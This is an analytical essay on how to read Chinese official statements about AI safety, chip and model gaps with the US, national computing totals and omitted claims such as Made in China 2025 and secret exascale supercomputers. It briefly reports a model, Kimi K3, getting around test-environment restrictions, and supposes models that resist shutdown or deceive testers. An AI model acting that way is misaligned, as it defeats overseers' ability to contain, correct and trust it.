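The May guidelines are more relevant to loss of control. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final decision. Framework 3.0 goes further in its warnings but has less force. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that the framework is not mandatory, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when judging a company.

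Testing is still incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, told 央视新闻 that China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of models' safeguards (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, a researcher at a state institute said that China had built an evaluation system combining companies' own tests, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Both may be right if the system exists but the tests are not yet good enough. Wang's admission is more informative because officials seldom volunteer gaps in their own work, though it could also be an argument for more funding for the centre.

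None of the warnings came with a visible budget for preventing loss of control. Xi announced no sum for safety research in his speech, and his most specific commitments were to training and applications abroad. Chen asked for more research into AI's basic principles, chips and software, but the published accounts of the essay give no figure either.

There is little sign of enforcement against dangerous models. One ChinaTalk writer noted that Z.ai and Moonshot had released powerful open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, apparently without close scrutiny, and that the government did not seem to check new models for hacking or biological capabilities. In August researchers reported that Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a test environment, a domestic example of the behaviour the framework warns about. The Reuters report on China's preparations mentions the incident but no Chinese response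 to it.

Some control may happen out of public view. The same ChinaTalk writer pointed out that Chinese developers talk regularly and informally with regulators, and would probably seek approval privately before releasing anything that looked dangerous. Three ChinaTalk writers put the chance that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos would come out with minimal intervention at 20, 35 and 45 percent. A fourth thought the most likely outcome, at 45 percent, was that the state would keep such a model secret. People who follow the subject closely therefore thought strict control was quite possible, though they had not yet seen it.

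Officials promised legislation several times. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into a broader AI law. In September Chen called for faster progress on specific laws. ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026) reports that on 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said China would speed up the legislation itself and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The language had become firmer, and a powerful economic agency was now making the promise as well as diplomats. It was still only a promise, and a law could deal mostly with content, data and industrial support.

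### Which actions would be convincing

Sceptics can object that action is sometimes for show too. A government may publish safety rules to look responsible, or cite safety to justify censorship. The objection has some force here, because Chen put political security first and China's most developed AI rules deal with what people see and share. Labels on AI-made videos protect the public from fraud but also help the authorities trace political rumours.

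Three quantities help to sort the measures. Let *K* be what a measure costs the leadership, *B* what it gains from the measure even if loss of control is imaginary, and *S* the extra gain it expects if it believes that danger is real. The measure is a good test of belief when

**B < K < B + S**

The leadership would then adopt the measure if it believes the danger is real and reject it if it doubts the danger. If *B* is larger than *K*, it would adopt the measure either way, so readers learn almost nothing about its fears from the adoption.

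Labelling rules fail this test because they are useful for political control. The framework also fails, because it requires little of the leadership and makes China look responsible. The court opinion has ordinary benefits for people whose faces or voices have been copied. Of the completed measures, the agent guidelines come closest to passing, because companies have to work on ways to interrupt their own products. Even so, a government that only wanted reliable software and fewer data leaks might have issued them. Chen's essay complains of agents, including a popular open-source one nicknamed "lobster", whose flaws let outsiders take over users' devices.

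The reported plan to restrict the most advanced models would require a much bigger sacrifice. Chinese companies would lose foreign users, and Xi would have to explain the change to the developing countries that had just heard him praise openness. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported that regulators might limit a model to domestic use or bar it from public release altogether. Keeping a model inside China would suggest that officials think it is powerful, but they might simply want to deny a hacking tool to foreigners and keep it for themselves. Barring it from Chinese companies as well would give up much of its economic value, and would be better evidence that officials fear the model.

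Even a complete ban on release would not reveal whether officials feared the model's own behaviour or what Chinese citizens might do with it. We would also need to know the reason for the ban. If regulators held back a profitable model because it had resisted shutdown or deceived its testers, censorship would be a poor explanation. A law that required tests for such behaviour before release and let regulators block models that failed would also be hard to dismiss as show, provided they used that power against a leading Chinese company.

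## Statements on how far China trails the United States in AI

Outsiders can check some of what Chinese officials and executives say about China's own models, chips and computing capacity, unlike warnings that AI will escape human control, which nobody can yet test. For four such statements from 2025 and 2026, readers can compare what the speaker stood to gain with what was true.

### The speakers and their standing

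The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its second on the subject since October 2018, when it held the first. It holds study sessions on various topics about every six weeks, and at each one an outside expert lectures and Xi gives a speech. The choice of topic can show what the senior leadership considers important, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Outsiders know Xi's speech on AI mainly from the official readout, which DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists, calls the most extensive public account.

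That readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), credits China with a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in overall AI strength. In the next sentence Xi says, "We must face disparities head-on, redouble our efforts". He lists high-end chips and basic software among the technologies China still has to master, and counts data, industry and a huge market among its advantages. He does not say which country China trails or by how much.

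Ren Zhengfei speaks for Huawei, a company that designs the Ascend AI chips. On 10 June 2025, People's Daily published an interview with him on its front page. Tom's Hardware's *Our single chips still lag behind the US by a generation* reported that Ren said the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's single chips were still a generation behind American ones. He added that Huawei made up for this by linking many chips together. Caixin's *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won’t Hold China Back in AI* (2025) led with the confident part of the interview, in which Ren pointed to China's energy supply, its telecommunications networks and its factories' rapid adoption of AI.

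Xie Cun, who heads the industry ministry's information and communications bureau, announces the computing totals at government press conferences. In July 2026 Xie put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS, according to the Xinhua report *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. By October the total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026).

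The fourth statement is an essay by Zhou Li (2026), *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"). It appeared on 23 September on the platform of the news site Shanghai Observer, under the name of the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club. Zhou wrote that the gap in frontier technology between China and the United States "keeps narrowing". In 2020 the South China Morning Post quoted a Zhou Li who had been deputy director of the Party's International Liaison Department, which handles relations with foreign parties. This is probably the same person, but a shared name is not proof.

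| Statement | Speaker's standing | Claim about China |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout, April 2025 | The general secretary, in a vetted text | Great progress overall, with gaps to close |
| Ren interview, June 2025 | A company founder, on the front page of the Party's newspaper | Single chips a generation behind |
| Computing totals, July and October 2026 | A bureau director speaking for a ministry | Capacity more than doubled in a year |
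| Zhou's article, September 2026 | Probably a retired official, writing as an individual | The gap keeps narrowing |

The two modest statements appeared on more prominent platforms than Zhou's, but they are more than a year older. Zhou's confidence does not show that the leadership has changed its mind since April 2025, because Zhou does not speak for it.

### Who gains from modesty, and who from confidence

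Officials' motives are fairly clear when they address a domestic audience. Admitting a gap gives ministries and companies a reason to work harder and ask for money, while reporting success encourages firms and investors and lets officials take credit for it.

The effect abroad is much harder to predict. An American official who believes Chinese chips are a generation behind may decide that export controls are unnecessary, or that they are working and should stay. One who believes China has nearly caught up may decide that the controls have failed, or that they need to be tighter. So even if we knew Beijing wanted looser controls, we could not tell whether it would do better to present China as weak or strong in AI.

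Two chip company leaders made opposite claims about Chinese technology within about three weeks of each other in 2025, although both companies would have gained from looser export controls. DW (2025) reported that in May Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the controls a failure because Chinese companies were using advanced technology developed in China. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent and that the company had lost billions of dollars. Ren then said that the Chinese technology was not so powerful.

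Ren had an obvious reason to say that Huawei's chips lagged behind American ones. Washington had warned in May that companies using Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, as AFP's *Huawei founder says chips still lag 'one generation' behind US* (2025) noted, and the penalties could include prison. American and Chinese negotiators were holding trade talks in London when the interview came out. Tom's Hardware asked whether the admission was a sign of what Beijing wanted.

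But Ren had sounded just as modest before the talks. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying of Huawei, "we are still struggling", and reported his claim that most other Chinese companies had more computing power because they faced no sanctions. He would probably have been modest in June 2025 even without the talks, so his tone is poor evidence of a message to the negotiators. The editors' decision to put him on the front page that day is better evidence, because they could have printed the interview inside the paper or a month later.

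Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, offers a domestic explanation for that decision. Ren argued that China would never catch up without basic research, and the newspaper's prominent treatment showed how much the leadership valued such work. Xi had also called for stronger basic research at the Politburo session six weeks earlier. Telling Chinese readers that they are behind and what to do about it makes sense even without a foreign audience.

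Still, the interview had a foreign audience. On the day it was published, the press-release service PR Newswire distributed an English version, Global Times' *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025). The next day China Daily carried Ma (2025), *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs*, in which industry insiders said American restrictions were speeding up China's progress. Foreign readers thus got two arguments against the controls from one interview, that Huawei is too weak to justify them and that they are making it stronger. These arguments are in tension, which makes a carefully planned message seem less likely. Editors at separate outlets may have picked the part they liked.

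The Politburo readout looks even less like an attempt to lull Washington. The admission reached foreign readers the next day, when Business Recorder quoted Xi as saying that China must "recognise the gaps". But the same readout says that China should "win superiority" in AI, which a text meant to make China look harmless would have left out. China Daily was also open about the ambition. Its front-page article, *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), put the drive for first-mover advantage in the line below the headline and Xi's call to overcome problems with chips and software in the first paragraph.

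The readout is therefore good evidence that the leaders thought China was behind in chips. They told their own officials to concentrate on high-end chips, and if they had believed China already led, that instruction would have wasted scarce money and engineers. The readout is weaker evidence about AI models, because it does not compare China's models with anyone else's.

The ministry is the most likely beneficiary of the computing totals. In October Xie said the capacity strongly supported China's AI industry and promised to expand it further. A large total makes the ministry look competent and its next projects look worthwhile. Zhou's article came out in Chinese the day before Xi and Trump met in Washington, but it reads as encouragement for people at home. It describes Chinese companies making a collective breakthrough with cheap, open models that challenge the American business of selling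 access to closed ones.

### How a second audience can make a claim credible

All four speakers could expect both Chinese and foreign readers. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) analyzed when listeners should believe claims that nobody can verify and that are made to two audiences.

Suppose a speaker knows whether China's AI chips are strong or weak. At home, provincial governments are deciding whether to buy the chips. If these governments believe the chips are strong, the speaker gains 3 when they are right, because the new computing centres will work, but only 1 when they are wrong, because complaints will follow the sales. Abroad, American officials who believe the chips are strong will tighten export controls, and the speaker loses 2 whether the chips are strong or weak. The speaker gains and loses nothing with an audience that thinks the chips are weak.

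| Who hears the claim of strength | Result for a strong speaker | Result for a weak speaker | What listeners learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home audience only | 3 | 1 | Nothing, because both claim strength |
| Foreign audience only | −2 | −2 | Nothing, because both claim weakness |
| Both, foreign cost 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | The truth |
| Both, foreign cost 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Nothing, because both claim weakness |
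| Both, foreign cost 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Nothing, because both claim strength |

Neither audience has good reason to believe what the speaker tells it in private. When the claim is public and the foreign cost is 2, only a strong speaker gains by claiming strength, and a weak one does better by admitting weakness. Both audiences can then believe the claim, even though the speaker is no more honest than before. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". One of their examples is a company that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor.

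For a claim to be credible in this example, the foreign cost has to lie between the two gains at home:

**weak speaker's gain at home < cost abroad < strong speaker's gain at home**

The condition can be used to assess Ren's admission more exactly. By June 2025 Washington was already treating Huawei's chips as a threat, so if Ren had stayed silent, both audiences would have gone on thinking the chips were strong. With the numbers above, silence gives a company with strong chips a payoff of 1 and a company with weak chips −1, while claiming weakness gives either company 0. Only the company with weak chips would gain by claiming weakness, so Ren's admission would be credible. But American sanctions may well have hurt Huawei more than its reputation at home helped it. If the foreign cost is 4, a company with strong chips would also gain by playing them down, and the admission would not be evidence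 of weakness. Outsiders cannot observe these costs directly, so they cannot determine from the model alone whether Ren was sincere.

Farrell and Gibbons also show why a speaker may prefer to be vague. If, without new information, the provinces would buy the chips and the Americans would leave the controls alone, a strong speaker who stays vague gets 3 instead of 1, and a weak one gets 1 instead of 0. A readout that mentions both a great leap and a gap, and measures neither, could suit such a speaker, but only if Americans assume that China is weak unless they hear otherwise. The warning about Ascend chips shows that they were not assuming this, so the explanation does not fit the April readout.

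Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games of this type and found that senders conveyed more information when the theory allowed for a truthful outcome. Adding a second audience also changed what senders communicated. In the original model, which has two kinds of speaker, a speaker with good reason to be honest to each audience separately also has reason to be honest to both together. But McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three kinds and found cases where information gets through in private but no public claim is credible.

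The model also leaves out much of what matters in China. It has one speaker, whereas Xi, Ren, Xie and the editors of People's Daily have different interests. It does not account for reputation, and it assumes that listeners cannot check what they are told, although a province that buys a thousand Ascend chips will find out within weeks whether Ren described them correctly.

### Checking the models

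Zhou's article is the easiest of the four to check because it relies on public tests. According to Zhou, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, fourth among 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 also came first in a website coding test. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding security flaws, higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Mythos 5. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was close to the best closed models on a well-known software engineering test.

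These results support the claim that Chinese models are near the frontier. Zhou was also fairly careful, repeating that each win applied to a particular test and reporting the fourth place as well as the first places. However, a writer who looks through enough tests can usually find some that a favoured model wins. If Chinese models led in three tests out of ten, an article describing only those three could be accurate and still make readers believe that China was ahead. The overall ranking, in which China was not first, is therefore better evidence than the individual wins.

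Zhou gives rankings from only one summer, so fourth place also doesn't establish that the gap is narrowing. By November, newer American models held the top three places in the same ranking, so the July position was out of date.

Whether the gap is narrowing may also depend on whether it is measured in points or months. Suppose the best American score on some test rises by 1 point a month and the best Chinese score is 10 points lower, which puts China 10 months behind. A year later, the American score is rising by 3 points a month and the Chinese score is 15 points lower, which puts China 5 months behind. An official could truthfully say that the gap had narrowed in months, even as a rival truthfully said that it had widened in points.

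Public tests have two other weaknesses. Developers can train a model to do well on a widely used test, which makes it look better than it is at ordinary work. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can use, while laboratories in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones. A comparison of released models could therefore differ from the comparison that the two governments care about most.

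### Checking the chips

Ren's claim that Huawei's chips were "one generation behind" was fairly accurate when he made it. Huawei later rated the Ascend 910C, its best chip in mid-2025, at about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs nearly 1,000 trillion, and by June 2025 Nvidia was already selling its successor.

These figures come from the manufacturers, and a chip may perform worse in use than its specifications suggest. Semafor's *Huawei chips ‘one generation behind’ US, CEO says* (2025) noted that The Information had reported Huawei's chips regularly overheating, and said Ren had largely confirmed this. Ren had confirmed that Huawei was behind, but that doesn't confirm the overheating. A chip could be only one generation behind in speed and much further behind in reliability, which matters when thousands of chips have to run together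 for weeks.

Ren's statement that Huawei is behind refers to a "single" chip. If Huawei links enough of its chips, together they can match a smaller number of American ones, though they need more electricity and more equipment to connect them. Ren's two claims, that the chip is behind and that the results are good enough, are therefore compatible. Americans who wanted tighter controls could quote one claim, and those who thought the controls useless could quote the other.

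Zhou reported a widespread view in the industry that the main limit on AI computing had moved from a shortage of chips to a shortage of electricity. That would favor China, which Ren too had described as strong in energy. But it may be true only for American companies, because Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips. The April 2025 readout named chips as a priority and did not mention electricity. Zhou may have been describing a real change since then, or making a statement about the world as a whole and letting readers apply it to China.

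### What a national computing total adds up

The ministry's totals look more precise than anything Ren or Zhou said, and they are the easiest to misread.

| Date | Total in EFLOPS | Growth over a year | Implied total a year earlier | Number format in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 177% | 789 | FP16 |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 146% | 1,054 | None |

FP16 means that the computer stores each number in 16 binary digits, or bits. A chip does more operations a second when the numbers are shorter, and AI developers often accept the loss of precision. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion operations a second with 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for physics simulations, nearly 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers and nearly 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The same chip can therefore add very different amounts to a national total, depending on which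 format is used for the count.

The confusion gets worse when people compare countries. If one country reports 100 EFLOPS in FP16 and another reports 150 in an 8-bit format, the second has less computing power despite its higher figure, because its total is only about 75 EFLOPS in FP16. Some manufacturers double their ratings again by assuming that the chip can skip calculations involving zeros, which many programs don't allow.

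Xinhua's October report did not give the number format for the total, and neither did Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026) when the ministry repeated the total on 24 November. The simplest explanation is that the format stayed the same and somebody left out the label. Switching every chip from 16 bits to 8 would have roughly doubled the total, but it rose by only 19 percent between June and September. This comparison cannot rule out a change for some of the chips.

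The total of 2,592 EFLOPS is physically possible. In FP16, it equals the rated speed of about 2.6 million H100s. Zhou's article mentions a data centre under construction in Finland that will need 75 megawatts for 60,000 AI chips, or 1.25 kilowatts each. At that rate, 2.6 million chips would need a little over 3 gigawatts. Zhou also quotes a forecast by the research company Gartner that the world's data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of about 64 gigawatts. Even if Chinese chips needed three times as much power for the same work, China's AI computing would use about 15 percent of that average. A total exaggerated by 50 percent would still pass this check, though a wildly inflated one would not.

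Even a correct total could mislead, because it combines chips that aren't interchangeable. To train a frontier model, a company needs tens of thousands of fast chips in one place with very fast connections between them. A hundred centres with a thousand older chips each might add as many EFLOPS to the total but be useless for that, though they could run finished models for nearby customers. The announced totals don't show how many chips are foreign or Chinese, how old the chips are or how large the biggest sites are. They presumably also leave out any machines China has chosen not to announce.

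The totals also do not show how much of the capacity is working. In July Xie said that 71.4 percent of rack space in the country's computing facilities was in use. That figure covers all computing facilities, not just those for AI, and it counts any rack with equipment in it, even if the chips are waiting for customers. The ministry gave no American total for comparison, so the figures establish rapid growth but do not show whether China is catching up.

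### What accuracy says about motive

None of the four statements looks invented. China did have gaps in chips in 2025, Ren's estimate fits the published ratings, the computing totals are plausible, and Chinese models were about as good as Zhou said, though Zhou did not show that they were gaining on American ones. This does not show that the four speakers were only trying to inform people.

Ren and People's Daily could choose which true statements to make without anyone being able to expose them as lies. Ren could have talked only about Huawei's large systems, and People's Daily could have led its front page with a Chinese model that had just beaten an American one. To work out the purpose of a claim, readers have to ask which other true statements the speaker could have made and why the speaker chose this one.

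Accuracy does help answer the narrower question of what the speaker knew. Ren almost certainly knew how his own chips performed, so his accurate statement probably matched his belief. It also carried some risk for Huawei, which was trying to sell those chips to Chinese customers. Zhou's accurate statements came from public rankings that foreigners could also read, so they don't show what Chinese leaders have learned privately from their own laboratories.

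The computing totals can become more informative with time because the ministry publishes them regularly. If it reported a growth rate only in good quarters, readers would have reason to suspect that it was choosing figures for effect. In October it published a growth rate 31 percentage points lower than in July, which is slight evidence against this. The October report did not repeat the figure for rack use, but a reporter may have cut it for space, and one missing figure proves little. If later reports also omit the figure, the most likely reason is that it has fallen.

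## Omitted claims: Made in China 2025 and the undisclosed supercomputers

Officials can also influence readers by dropping a claim they used to make or by never announcing an achievement. The omissions from the 2026 summit readouts are too recent to investigate properly, but two older ones lasted for years. In 2018 Chinese state media almost stopped mentioning Made in China 2025, the country's best-known industrial plan. By late 2021 China reportedly had the two fastest supercomputers in the world, but it had entered neither in the public ranking.

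Analysts investigate an omission like this by counting how often a term appears over time, looking for leaked instructions to the media, and checking whether budgets and projects continue after officials stop using the term.

### The plan and the foreign reaction

In May 2015, China's cabinet issued Made in China 2025 (State Council, 2015), a plan to make Chinese manufacturers more competitive and less dependent on foreign goods. It covered ten sectors, including information technology, robots and electric vehicles. In October, an advisory committee published a roadmap known as the Green Book (国家制造强国建设战略咨询委员会, *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术创新绿皮书*, 2015). Its preface described Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong" (大而不强), an admission similar to later ones about chips.

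The roadmap contained more than 250 targets, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025). Chinese companies were to supply half of the country's semiconductors by 2020 and 70 percent of its industrial robots by 2025. The government called these targets non-binding, although a vice premier had publicly endorsed them. After the targets became an embarrassment abroad, officials described the roadmap as just a think tank exercise, according to *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors on Its Own Policies*, a New York Times report carried by WRAL.

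Americans were slow to notice the plan. Eliot Chen's *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?* found only 17 articles mentioning it in five American news outlets from 2014 to 2017. People's Daily and Xinhua published more than 1,400 from 2015 to 2017. A critical study by the Berlin think tank MERICS in December 2016 brought the plan wider attention. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative mentioned the plan 116 times in the report that launched the trade war.

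### How the name disappeared

Chen collected every article in People's Daily and Xinhua that contained the plan's Chinese name, up to mid-2019. The articles almost stopped on 17 May 2018, with only about 40 in the following year. Asia Times (2019) quotes another count, by the writer Audrey Jiajia Li, in which Xinhua used the name more than 140 times in the first half of 2018 but not after 5 June. Chen did find Xinhua articles after that date, so Li may have searched a different part of the agency's output or looked only at the first few weeks after it.

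Chen's totals are hard to reconcile. The database has 2,542 Chinese articles, which leaves about 1,000 outside the three busy years and the quiet one, far more than expected for the few remaining months. The article counts are therefore uncertain, but an error in them would probably not change the date of the break much.

A count of mentions shows when the name vanished, but not whether anyone ordered editors to drop it. *Facing U.S. blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message* (Martina, Yao and Chen 2018), published by Reuters on 25 June 2018, reported that three state-media journalists had been told not to use the name, while two others had received no such instruction. The same month, the website China Digital Times published a leaked directive that repeated the ban. Chen takes the directive as confirmation that the Propaganda Department had issued an earlier order.

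Leaked directives are hard to authenticate. China Digital Times sometimes withholds the name of the issuing body to protect its source, as it did in *Minitrue* (2019), a later directive banning websites from publishing trade war news. For Made in China 2025, the directive, the journalists' accounts and the article counts all agree, and a forger could not have faked the counts. Two journalists had heard nothing about the order, which suggests that it did not reach every newsroom or reached some late.

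Even a genuine directive may not reveal its purpose. In July 2018 four people working for Chinese media told the South China Morning Post about other instructions on the trade war, and the newspaper's story appears in Dovere (2018), *Don't mention the trade war*. Editors had to avoid linking the dispute to falling share prices, so as not to spread panic. Censors were managing Chinese readers' fears while also removing a name that annoyed Americans.

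Use of the name followed the state of negotiations with Washington, which is hard to explain if the leadership had simply grown tired of the slogan. Trade talks had failed two weeks before the break in its use. In the week of the break, President Trump announced relief for ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that Washington had cut off from American parts. Five of the 40 or so later articles were about relations with Europe, including one on a meeting between Xi and the French president. After another round of American talks collapsed in May 2019, the name began to reappear, both in attacks on the United States and in ordinary domestic news.

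### What continued without the name

In January 2018 the industry ministry praised the plan's "significant and symbolic achievements". By July the ministry made only muted references to it, but its spokesman still called the plan a long-term strategy, as Mai reported in *Beijing continues to play down 'Made in China 2025'*. In December the central government removed the name from its guidance to local governments, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on 'Made in China 2025'*. In the previous version, from 2016, the government had set up a special fund under that name and told local governments to support related projects.

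This was a bigger step than silencing newspapers, because local officials act on such guidance. If the leaders still wanted the industries built, they had to tell those officials in other words. They did so in March 2019, when the premier's annual report omitted the name but promised to promote many of the same industries, as Wei (2019) described in *Beijing Drops Contentious ‘Made in China 2025’ Slogan, but Policy Remains*. Chen found that state media used the older phrase "indigenous innovation" about as often as before and "core technology" somewhat more.

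Later assessments agree that the policy survived. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* concludes that the policy's core objectives continued under other frameworks. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China’s Industrial Policies* (2026) finds that the newest five-year plan intensifies efforts in the sectors where China still has gaps, such as semiconductors and aerospace.

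The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission puts state-led investment in semiconductors at more than $150 billion by 2024, but that is a running total, and some of the money was committed before the name "Made in China 2025" disappeared. A year-by-year budget would be better evidence. The commission also judged that China had broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors. China fell short in semiconductors, with 16.6 percent self-sufficiency in 2020 against a target of 50 percent, and in robots, with 52 percent of the home market against a target of 70 percent.

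If the leaders expected to miss the targets, that would explain silence about semiconductors better than it would explain dropping the name of the whole plan, which included electric vehicles, one of its great successes. Officials may well have had doubts about semiconductors by 2018, since analysts cited by the commission thought those targets had rested on highly optimistic projections. But the first semiconductor deadline was still two years away.

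### Supercomputers missing from the ranking

TOP500 ranks the world's most powerful supercomputers every June and November. Entry is voluntary. An operator runs Linpack, a benchmark that measures how fast a machine does 64-bit arithmetic, and submits the result. An exascale machine reaches at least one exaflops, the unit written as EFLOPS in the industry ministry's computing totals.

Chinese officials used to talk openly about reaching this goal. The director of the supercomputing centre in Jinan expected an exascale machine by the first half of 2021, according to TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*. But by June 2019 the government had become more cautious. Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that decision makers had kept a new machine, faster than America's best, out of the ranking to avoid inflaming trade tensions (*China ‘has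 decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’*). Washington still put five Chinese supercomputer developers on its trade blacklist that same month.

In October 2021 The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that China had two exascale machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3. It had got its first hint in April from a contact at a Chinese facility, who was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised abroad. The benchmark results dated from March, a month before the US government blacklisted seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations.

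Scientific papers soon gave outsiders firmer evidence. In *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) described a simulation of a quantum computer on "the new Sunway supercomputer". The simulation used 107,520 processors with nearly 42 million cores and reached 1.2 exaflops. That figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the ranking uses 64-bit numbers, so it does not by itself show that the machine reached one exaflop on Linpack.

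Readers could estimate the Linpack speed from other details:

- Each processor has six groups of cores, and the paper gives a peak of 4.7 trillion calculations a second for two groups, or about 14 trillion per processor. *New Sunway*, a page of technical notes, lists nearly the same figure for 64-bit work.
- 107,520 processors × 14 trillion ≈ **1.5 exaflops** at peak.
- An earlier Sunway machine reached 74 percent of its peak on Linpack. At that rate the new one would reach about **1.1 exaflops**.

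Conference talks gave similar evidence. In November 2021 David Kahaner, who runs a programme that follows Asian technology, gave Linpack speeds of 1.05 exaflops for OceanLight and 1.3 for Tianhe-3, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, now gives about 1.22 exaflops for OceanLight and 1.57 for Tianhe-3 after an upgrade. Frontier, the first American exascale machine, went into production in May 2022.

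OceanLight's existence and size are therefore well established, but the exact speeds of both machines are uncertain. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the Linpack benchmark, said in 2022 that he had received no results for either machine and that their performance "remains a mystery" (South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*).

The secrecy was odd because the researchers submitted their work for the Gordon Bell Prize, one of the most coveted awards in supercomputing, so every specialist would hear of it. Slashdot's *How China Built an Exascale Supercomputer Out of Old 14nm Tech* describes a paper by another Chinese team on training an AI model, BaGuaLu, across more than 37 million of OceanLight's cores. Morgan thinks China deliberately let enough information reach American experts for word to get out. Officials may also have only wanted to avoid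 headlines, and the scientists may have published because their careers depended on it.

### Why silence cannot prove concealment

Silence alone can't make a suspected supercomputer more likely to exist. If the machine doesn't exist, silence is certain, because nobody can submit a real result from it, so the likelihood ratio can never be above 1. Suppose a reader starts at even odds. If China enters 80 percent of its best machines, silence is only 20 percent likely when the machine exists. The ratio is then 0.2, which lowers the probability that the machine exists to about 17 percent. If China has stopped entering its best machines altogether, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent. The papers and talks made it likely that OceanLight and Tianhe-3 exist.

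The same reasoning applies to Made in China 2025. A cancelled plan would almost certainly disappear from the news, but a continuing one might too. On its own, the name's disappearance was evidence that the plan had ended. Only the successor policies and continued support for the same industries showed otherwise.

Once other evidence has established that something exists, its absence from public texts still has several possible explanations:

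| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Made in China 2025 | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of sanctions or other foreign pressure | Silence that follows foreign events | Good fit: the name vanished after failed talks and survived in articles on Europe | Good fit: sources cited trade tensions in 2019 |
| Embarrassment at home | Silence about failures only | Poor fit: successful sectors lost the name too | Poor fit: the machines ran large scientific programs |
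| Change of policy | Money and projects stop | Contradicted by later plans | Contradicted by new machines |
| Ordinary replacement or loss of interest | A slow fade without orders | Poor fit: the break was sudden and ordered | Possible: many American companies also skip the ranking |

Specialists gave The Next Platform another explanation for the missing supercomputers: China may not have wanted to take first place only to lose it quickly to Frontier. Frontier arrived late, so the Chinese machines could have led the ranking in both June and November 2021, but Chinese officials may not have foreseen the delay.

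Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* noted that the country's own ranking also left out the exascale machines, so the omission affected readers in China too. The 100 systems listed in 2024 had a combined speed of 1.406 exaflops (Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*), about the speed of one omitted machine. China may still have left the machines out because of foreign readers, since American officials can read a Chinese list as easily as an international one.

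### LineShine in 2026

China returned to the top in June 2026 with a different machine, LineShine in Shenzhen. It reached 2.198 exaflops and beat America's El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reported that the analyst Addison Snell was more surprised that China had submitted the machine than by its speed. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, thought China hoped to convince the world that export controls were useless.

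Fear of sanctions could explain the earlier silence even though it did not stop this announcement. LineShine uses processors designed in China, so its builders had less to lose from being cut off. They were also selective about what they disclosed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives detailed figures for the machine's processors, memory and power use, but notes that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process are "not stated". The builders may have wanted credit for the machine while protecting a supplier from American penalties, or they may have regarded the process as an ordinary trade secret.

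State media now publicise the ranking. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) celebrated the supercomputer's second win in November. In June, a Global Times editorial, *Chinese supercomputer returns to the world's top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026), had listed the American sanctions imposed during the nine years it took China to regain first place. It did not mention OceanLight or Tianhe-3, though two exascale machines built under those sanctions would have been excellent evidence for its argument that restrictions had failed. The editors may have known that the subject was still off limits, or they may have kept to officially confirmed facts.

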